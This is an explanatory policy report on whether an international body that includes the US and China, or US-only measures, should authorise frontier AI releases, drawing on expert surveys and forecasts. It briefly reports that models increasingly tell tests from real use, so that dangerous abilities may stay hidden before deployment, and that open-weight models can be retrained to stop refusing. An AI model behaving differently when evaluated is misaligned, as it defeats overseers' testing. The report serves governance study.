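# An international body to authorise frontier AI models: expert support and comparison with US-only policies

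## What pre-release authority means and who would hold it

Pre-release authority is the legal power to permit, delay or refuse the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model outside the company that made it. Regulators already have this kind of power over new medicines and aircraft. Some AI experts want an international body that includes the United States and China to have it over the most capable AI models. Others would give it to national governments, or would let governments test models while companies keep the final decision on release. Whether an expert supports one of these arrangements, thinks it would work, and expects governments to adopt it are separate questions.

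### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job, such as ranking search results. The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so a law needs a more fixed criterion. Many proposals use a compute threshold, under which a rule applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. More computation has generally produced more capable models. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output.

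The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework have reference points near that figure, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security-policy centre in Geneva. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but exempts firms with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in AI research spending. Such a rule is easy to apply because operations can be counted. However, they measure the computation that went into a model rather than its ability, and better training methods get the same ability out of less computation. Yet the House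 bill would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

The case for a check on these models rests mainly on two fears. The nearer one is misuse, since people could use a model to attack computer networks or make weapons. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The other fear is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

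Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass death, but there is no agreed size at which harm becomes catastrophic, so any estimate of the risk needs a stated threshold. The House bill sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. On a separate question, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

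### Why the check falls at release

Before release, a single company holds the model, so testers can examine it in one place. What happens afterwards depends on the form of the release. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options by level of access. Users may reach a model only through an application such as a chatbot, or they may send it requests from their own software through an interface known as an API. In both cases the model stays on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, fix faults and withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and that the company disabled both for every customer that day.

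Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but they cannot remove copies from private machines. The developer cannot make users install a fix, and a person with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The decision before release is therefore the last one that any authority will get. Blocking a release unnecessarily would also do significant harm, because open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

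Under the House bill, a company deploys, or releases, a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but not when it lends the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, so one model may come up for decision several times.

A check only at release would leave gaps. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She adds that barriers to release would not address these risks and would lengthen the period in which outside experts cannot examine a model its maker is already using. This is a good objection to any power that begins only at release, but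 it has less force against a regime that also covers training or internal use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models also now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before deployment.

### Degrees of power over a release

Governments' authority over a model before its release could range from a right to be told about it to a right to stop it from being built. Suppose an American company has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company's staff have found that Heron can write working attacks on common business software, and that its safeguards usually stop it from doing so. The company plans to sell access in two months and to publish the weights a year later.

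Notification is the weakest power. The company would tell an agency what Heron is, how much computation went into it and when it will go on sale, and would then release it on schedule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes earlier notice, with companies reporting frontier training runs while still planning them. Notice gives the agency no control over Heron, but the agency needs to know a model exists before it can ask to test it.

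Under voluntary testing, Heron's developer chooses whether to let government experts examine the model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with major developers, covering cybersecurity and biological risks among others. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for up to 30 days of government access, which is also voluntary. Even if Heron's developer agreed to testing, it could read the findings and change nothing.

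Under mandatory testing, a developer cannot decline an evaluation but still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. If its testers found that Heron's safeguards fail against a patient attacker, the company would have to publish the finding and its response, and could then release Heron. The company could also release Heron without any finding if CAISI missed the legal deadline. Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

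An agency has full pre-release authority only if it can refuse to authorise a release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national capacities, scores testing and authorisation separately, so a country can qualify for the top tier in testing without the power to stop a release. Anthropic wants the US government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the Federal Aviation Administration as the model, arguing that aircraft, like AI, are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

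An important difference between a licence and a power to block is what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a licence, Heron stays inside the company until the agency approves it, so delay costs the developer money. With a power to block, the public bears the risk of delay, because Heron goes on sale unless the agency acts in time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) analyses the licence version, in which the developer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The licence could cover API access, publication of the weights or both, so an agency might let Heron's developer sell access but not release the weights for download later.

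Either version needs a standard for refusing a release. Khan observes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's capacity to assist with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Without agreed methods, mandatory testing produces a poor report, whereas an authorising body could wrongly refuse a model or mistakenly approve one.

Control over training is the strongest power, because it applies before there is any model to release. Regulators might require the company to get approval for Heron's training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this kind of approval to that required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose an international agreement to limit the scale of training, to prevent the premature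 development of AI far more capable than people. A limit below 3 × 10²⁶ operations would prevent Heron from being trained, so Toner's question about internal use would not arise.

These names describe legal powers, but practice can differ. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the US government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. No statute gave the government the power to decide this, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that warns against government vetting, describes a similar shift in China, where regulators turned a light registration requirement into a veto by withholding approval. So two people who both favour "voluntary testing" may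 mean quite different arrangements.

### Who would hold the power

How much power an authority has and how many countries it binds are separate choices. A US-only policy is one that the United States adopts and enforces without an agreement with China. A bilateral measure binds both countries, whether or not other states join. A multilateral measure has a wider membership, and also counts as bilateral if it includes both the United States and China. The United States could refuse Heron a licence on its own authority, which would be a strong power with narrow coverage. The United States and China could also agree only to notify each other of large training runs, which would be a weak power covering developers in both countries. Covering both countries matters particularly for open-weight models, since Bengio and colleagues describe Chinese developers as especially important suppliers of them.

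The authorising body is the institution that holds pre-release authority. In the international proposal, the United States and China both belong to it. A bilateral measure does not strictly require a shared body, because each country's own agency could apply a common rule to its own companies. Either way, the two governments would need verification, which is a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. A US agency can demand records from Heron's developer under US law, but it has no such power over a laboratory in Beijing.

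### Support, effectiveness and feasibility

Support means that a person wants a measure adopted. Effectiveness is how much the measure would reduce risk if governments adopted and enforced it, and feasibility is how likely they are to do so. A measure can be high on one and low on another. Someone who thinks the danger lies in models larger than Heron could rate the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose as highly effective, since nobody would build such models, and still give it almost no chance of adoption. Notification is more feasible because it requires little of a company, but by itself it stops nothing. A person may also believe that licensing would work and that Congress would pass it, yet oppose it for fear that a president would use the power to reward friends, a danger the Center for American Progress discusses at length.

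*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses. In early 2025, 24 US-based participants judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of measure over three rounds. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards were among the least promising. This is weak evidence that the panel thought such rules would fail if enforced, because desirability covers drawbacks as well as benefits, and participants grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most categories over the three rounds.

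In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast is evidence of whether such restrictions are feasible, not of whether experts support them. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not count as such a restriction because the models were already on the market.

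## How experts compare an international body with US-only measures

As of early December 2026, there is no known survey in which experts compare US-only measures with an international body that includes the United States and China and can refuse releases. Such a survey would be the best evidence of what experts want. Without one, there is no reliable figure for how much experts support the body relative to US-only measures, or for how much risk they think the body would remove.

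An expert comparison of an international body with US-only measures may still exist, most likely in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's highlights of Wave 9, from May and June 2026, cover risks. Its highlights of Wave 10, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth. Neither mentions an international body, but a later wave could. Specialists in other fields have also answered surveys about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, and the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, concerns national security.

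If experts prefer an international licence to voluntary testing by a US agency, they might want a rule that also covers Chinese companies, or they might simply want a licence instead of a voluntary test. To distinguish these reasons, a survey would have to ask about the same licence issued by a US agency and by an international body. It would also need to ask about support, effectiveness and feasibility separately, because an expert could think the international licence safer and still put all available effort into the American one.

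### The 2023 survey of experts and voters

The closest substitute for a direct comparison is an October 2023 survey of AI experts and registered US voters, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Manning and colleagues, 2024). It asked about 18 risks, ranging from misinformation and biased systems to the collapse of civilisation, and whether AI should be managed internationally, by national governments or by companies. More than half of each group chose international management. About 15% of the experts and 26% of the voters chose companies, so at most about 35% of experts and 24% of voters chose national governments.

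Voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and wanted slower AI development. Yet majorities of both groups preferred international management, so people's level of worry alone does not explain that preference.

The expert result is fragile because only 118 of the 8,000 experts contacted gave complete responses, a rate of about 1.5%. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was self-selected. A small difference in willingness to respond could have changed the result. For example, if only 30% of the 8,000 favoured international management, but 2.5% of supporters and 1% of everyone else responded, the survey would show 52% support. The voter sample was larger, at 396, but still modest.

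A second problem is that the survey's options were vague. "International management" could mean shared safety standards, a scientific panel, a treaty among democracies or a body with a veto over releases. Respondents could choose it without accepting China as a member or agreeing that foreign officials could stop an American company from selling a model. The national option was just as vague and could have meant anything from voluntary testing to a licence. In October 2023, respondents also had no experience of the testing agreements and access orders of 2026. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the experts who replied liked the idea of international oversight, but it provides little evidence about the particular body in question.

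Earlier work suggests the same. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. Trust in an organisation is weaker evidence than support for giving it legal power, since a researcher may trust the United Nations to write principles without wanting it to license models. Low trust in Chinese companies could also count for or against an international body, because it is a reason to want those companies supervised and a reason to doubt that China would supervise them honestly.

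### Public preferences in the United States and China

Citizens' answers cannot replace those of experts, but a much larger survey of citizens shows that a general preference for international rules may not extend to the two countries that matter most here. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, put governments or technology companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have chosen between international safety rules run by companies and national safety rules run by governments. From many such choices, the researchers could work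 out how much each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

Across the seven countries, putting safety ahead of innovation made a difference of 12 percentage points, while respondents preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 points. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents favoured national ones and Americans showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less supportive of international governance because of their countries' competitive position, as studies of trade and environmental policy have found.

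People can prefer national rules without opposing international ones. When respondents rated each proposal separately, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale across the whole sample. People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job did not differ significantly from everyone else in their choice between national and international rules, although this group is not a sample of AI experts.

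Most US voters chose international management in 2023, but two years later Americans had no clear preference. Opinion may have changed, though the surveys also covered different subjects. The earlier one dealt with risks to society as a whole, while the later conjoint proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where the harm most obviously crosses borders. A proposal on releasing frontier models might produce a similar result for the same reason, but respondents did not consider one.

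Americans also look more internationalist in an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. US adults ranked international scientific organisations first among the entities that should determine how advanced AI develops, national regulators second, and the companies building it fourth. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. But an international scientific organisation sounds like a body of researchers, and the ranking does not measure how many Americans would accept a body in which the US and Chinese governments each have a say over the other country's AI products.

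### How LEAP works

LEAP is a three-year project that tracks what informed people expect from AI. Its experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. The project also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group are especially engaged participants from previous research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population.

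Each wave stays open for about three weeks. Panellists give numerical forecasts with written reasons, and the institute reports the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. The median doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A median of 5% could come from a group that mostly agrees on 5%, or from one split between people near zero and people at 20%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

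The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can ask a question again. It first did so in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. According to its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

Many LEAP forecasts depend on three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030, which the institute calls slow, moderate and rapid progress. When it published its first results in November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Panellists had to divide 100% probability among the three scenarios, so they could not assign any to slower progress.

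This mattered because the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was certain that AI in 2030 would fall far short of the slow scenario would still put 100% on "slow", the closest option. The institute would then have reported that the panellist was certain the slow scenario would come true. It agreed to describe the figures instead as the chance that each scenario would be the best match to reality.

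The Forecasting Research Institute made another error with the same question by treating forecast vote shares as probabilities. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match when they looked back at the end of 2030. A panellist who expected 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid" would write 30%, even if almost sure that most would choose "moderate". A blogger writing as titotal published a full analysis of the mistake. According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both that post and its report after the criticism.

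Neither error affects forecasts of what would happen if progress were slow or rapid, because panellists take the scenario as given when making them. The limited range still matters, because AI continues to improve even in the "slow" scenario. However, the complaint that this scenario was too ambitious is much weaker now than in 2025. Experts have since raised their expectations, and in July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark.

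The institute's full results are also worth reading alongside its summaries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the institute's post about Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment is a forecasting company with an interest in human forecasters, but readers can check its claim by comparing the post with the report.

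### What Wave 9 asked

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main risk question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for a forecast that assumed neither scenario, and reports those medians in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

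| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2050 and 2100, which matches the institute's summary. By 2030 it is more than twelve times as high, though from a very low base.

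In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society and government less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial even without AI.

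The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030. The range of dates shows how uncertain the median expert is about the timing, not how much experts disagree.

Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited enforcement powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

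### Why forecasts do not measure support or effect

None of these reasons implies that restrictions would be good, so two experts could both answer 50% even if one hoped for a restriction and the other dreaded it. The forecast is also weak evidence about whether an international body is feasible. A single restriction on one system by any of the three governments would satisfy the question, whereas the proposed body would need a standing power, a common standard and the agreement of China, which is not one of the three.

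The catastrophe forecasts compare risk in two different worlds, but they don't show that an international body would cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1% by slowing AI down. A body that controls releases might not slow research, because companies could keep training models and using them internally. The cause of a slowdown also matters. If progress is slow because the technical problems are hard, nobody has a much more capable system, but if two governments have forbidden certain models, someone may be building one in secret.

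The forecasts also already include the expected effects of some policies. An expert who expects a warning event to lead to strict rules will give a lower probability of catastrophe. The 5% is therefore not the risk without regulation, and subtracting a policy's supposed benefit from it could count the same benefit twice.

To estimate a policy's effect, the institute would have to ask for the risk with and without it, holding other assumptions fixed. A hypothetical expert might put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with no new measures, 4% with a US licence and 2% with a licence from an international body. The US licence would then reduce the risk by one percentage point and the international one by three. If the expert also gave the US licence a 50% chance of adoption and the international one 10%, the expected reductions would be 0.5 and 0.3 points. An expert could therefore consistently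 rate the international body as much more effective and still expect more from domestic law. The example does not account for whether pursuing one measure would help or hinder the other.

The institute has begun to collect forecasts with this structure, but from AI models rather than experts. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, takes the median of forecasts from four frontier AI models, and the accompanying white paper includes preliminary forecasts that depend on policy scenarios. The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% for the median expert on a similar question. These forecasts deserve some weight as evidence of a policy's possible effects, because AI models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. However, the benchmark's questions resolve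 within months, so it is a limited test of forecasts about 2050, and the models' forecasts are not evidence of what human experts think of a policy.

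## Which national and company measures experts rate highly

Experts have rated many measures that need no agreement with China, from company practices to federal rules, and their ratings seem to conflict. One panel ranked mandatory audits near the bottom of its list, while another rated outside audits among the most effective measures. Much of the conflict arises because the first panel was considering whether the United States could adopt mandatory audits, while the second assumed that the law required audits and that competent regulators enforced them.

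### Why a RAND panel favoured voluntary measures

The low rating for mandatory audits comes from the RAND Delphi study of early 2025, in which Romanosky and colleagues asked a panel about 11 categories of measure. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors ranked lowest. Participants thought most of the categories were uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and saw little chance that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years.

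Mandatory measures are harder to put in place than voluntary ones, which would explain their lower feasibility ratings. Before the government can require an audit of every frontier model, Congress has to pass a law, an agency has to hire people who can assess the models, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. A company can adopt a voluntary standard at its next board meeting. The timing may also have affected the ratings, since the panel answered in January and February 2025, as President Trump was beginning a second term. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on promising measures that do not involve the federal government, and they expect progress to depend on states, industry and non-governmental groups.

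Incentives to disclose risks include legal safe harbours and structured disclosure programmes. Suppose a university researcher finds a way around the safeguards on Heron, the imaginary model that can write working attacks on business software. Testing the flaw may breach the developer's terms of use, so the researcher could lose access or face a lawsuit. A legal safe harbour would protect this kind of good-faith testing. A structured disclosure programme would give the researcher somewhere to report the flaw, perhaps for a payment (a "bug bounty"), and give the developer time to fix it before anyone published it.

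These arrangements are cheap and probably useful, but they would not oblige Heron's developer to delay the release. They also work best once outsiders can use a model. If the developer publishes Heron's weights, it cannot recall them when a researcher later finds a serious flaw.

RAND says the panel had 24 members. A ThinkTankWeekly summary of Romanosky and colleagues gives 16, which may be the number who finished all three rounds. RAND's own figure is better to use. With a panel of either size, a few people changing their minds could reorder the categories.

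More importantly, ThinkTankWeekly reports that the experts thought nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only whether they were feasible in the political climate of the time. If so, mandatory rules were rated low because of that climate, and a change of government might reverse the rating. RAND's account, which is more authoritative, says the panel was unsure about desirability too. Some participants may therefore have thought mandatory rules a bad idea even if Congress would pass them.

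ThinkTankWeekly gives measures average effectiveness scores of 3.3 on AI developers, 3.0 on users who mean no harm and 2.3 on malicious users. This order is plausible because developers have a reputation and a business to lose, while a person planning an attack is unlikely to care about a safety standard. This is a reason to apply measures to developers before release, when attackers do not yet have the model.

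Part of the panel's political forecast has since proved correct. California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. But the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's models and had OpenAI limit a launch in June 2026, even though Congress had not passed a licensing law. The panel may therefore have underestimated how feasible government restrictions are, although these improvised interventions fall far short of a comprehensive federal regime.

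### What should trigger a rule, and who should set it

Any rule for frontier models must specify when it applies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about possible thresholds, meaning points fixed in advance beyond which a system needs extra safety measures. Researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts. Of these, 166 answered at least part of the survey and 116 completed it. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

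The statements covered four kinds of threshold, which would treat Heron differently:

- A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would catch Heron automatically, since its training used three times as many.
- A capability threshold, as the researchers defined it, pairs an ability with the safeguards it calls for. Heron could pass despite its skill at writing attacks if its safeguards were good enough.
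- A red line ignores safeguards. If the ability to write such attacks were a red line, Heron would cross it however well its developer had protected it.
- A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm. A regulator might refuse any model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage, if anyone could estimate that chance.

Respondents generally wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes. They widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. They disagreed about almost every other use of compute, and no statement in the survey divided them more than the statement that some thresholds should be based on it. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (average −0.17), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.79).

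Companies have an interest in avoiding a trigger that is hard to dispute, but the objections to using compute as one are not only self-interested. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 thought it should supplement other thresholds rather than stand alone. These answers are compatible with a rule like the one in the House bill if crossing 10²⁶ operations leads to an assessment, but they count against a rule that would refuse a release just for crossing that threshold.

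Of all the statements in the survey, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). The concern, as Schuett and colleagues summarise it, is that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

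Consistent with this worry, respondents rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) or set them now and hand the job to governments later (−1.03). They opposed governments acting alone much less strongly (−0.42), and most favoured panels of stakeholders. Support for broad panels is compatible with support for a government licence, since someone could want scientists, companies and civil society to help write the standard and one agency to apply it.

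Respondents agreed less on what should happen after a model exceeds a threshold. Most thought the company should disclose this publicly and tell key stakeholders, but they did not agree on any further step. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses was the second most divisive, and more than a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool. Being asked how to design thresholds may have led respondents to assume they are appropriate, so the results are better evidence of the designs experts prefer than of how many experts want thresholds at all.

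### How much risk "pragmatic" mitigations would leave

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study of how large the risks from AI are, rather than how rules should be designed. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study and recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a political disaster on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

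They made each estimate twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments would continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's mean estimates, including these:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
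| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% despite the mitigations. In total, five risks remained above 10%, compared with 18 under business as usual. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

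"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could belong in both. This overlap is one reason not to combine the estimates as if they were separate chances of disaster. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the risks were largely different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be not much higher than 10%.

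These numbers are largely not comparable with the much lower LEAP forecasts, where the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. LEAP counted only catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 times the MIT and Queensland death threshold. The MIT and Queensland definition also includes disasters that kill nobody, such as a series of cyberattacks that cost businesses $100 billion.

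The figures are also means rather than medians. If nine experts answer 5% and one answers 80%, the mean is 12.5% but the median is 5%. The panel disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a few very high estimates may have pulled some of the figures above 10%. Saeri and colleagues add that their participants are specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also say that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The 10% line is therefore a rough guide, and the difference between 9% for misalignment and 11% for power centralisation means little.

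The fall between the two scenarios is more interesting for policy, but the researchers deliberately defined "pragmatic mitigations" in one short sentence. They feared that a more specific definition, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. Experts may therefore have imagined different measures, such as voluntary testing, a federal licence, or an agreement between the US and China, which the definition did not exclude. The study therefore cannot show how much of the reduction national measures would achieve by themselves.

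The estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that companies or states racing to deploy AI will cut corners on safety, illustrates the problem. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger falls may partly reflect higher starting points, but this risk started lowest of the five in the table and still fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop. The panel evidently thought that practical measures could do a lot to reduce it. A US rule binding every American company might achieve this if the race is mainly between those companies, but if it is mainly between countries, the estimate would imply some form of international cooperation. The survey does not show which kind of race the experts had in mind.

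The remaining 12% for dangerous capabilities is just as ambiguous. It could mean that national measures cannot do enough, or that "pragmatic" measures are too weak and a stricter national law would help. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public website, argues that the world might still be at risk if one country regulates dangerous capabilities and others do not. The argument is sensible, but it is the researchers' own. They did not ask the panel which mitigations would work or which governments should adopt.

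For nearly every risk, the experts assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category for any body that makes or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines. That category would include both a US agency and an international authorising body. The experts clearly thought companies should not manage the risks alone, but their ratings don't show whether they preferred a US or an international authority.

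### Earlier surveys of company practices

Experts already strongly supported testing and outside scrutiny of AI companies in 2023. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society responded to 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. About 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use powerful models and hire external "red teams" to attack the models.

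Nearly every practice won majority support, so the lowest-ranked ones are more informative. Notifying a government before deployment ranked 46th by average agreement, and registering large training runs with one ranked 43rd. Treating internal use of a model as seriously as its external release, which would address Toner's objection to checks that begin at release, ranked 45th. The experts did not oppose these practices, which all had positive average scores, but they were less enthusiastic about state involvement than about testing itself. Company respondents were more favourable on average than academics, so industry resistance does not explain the lower rankings.

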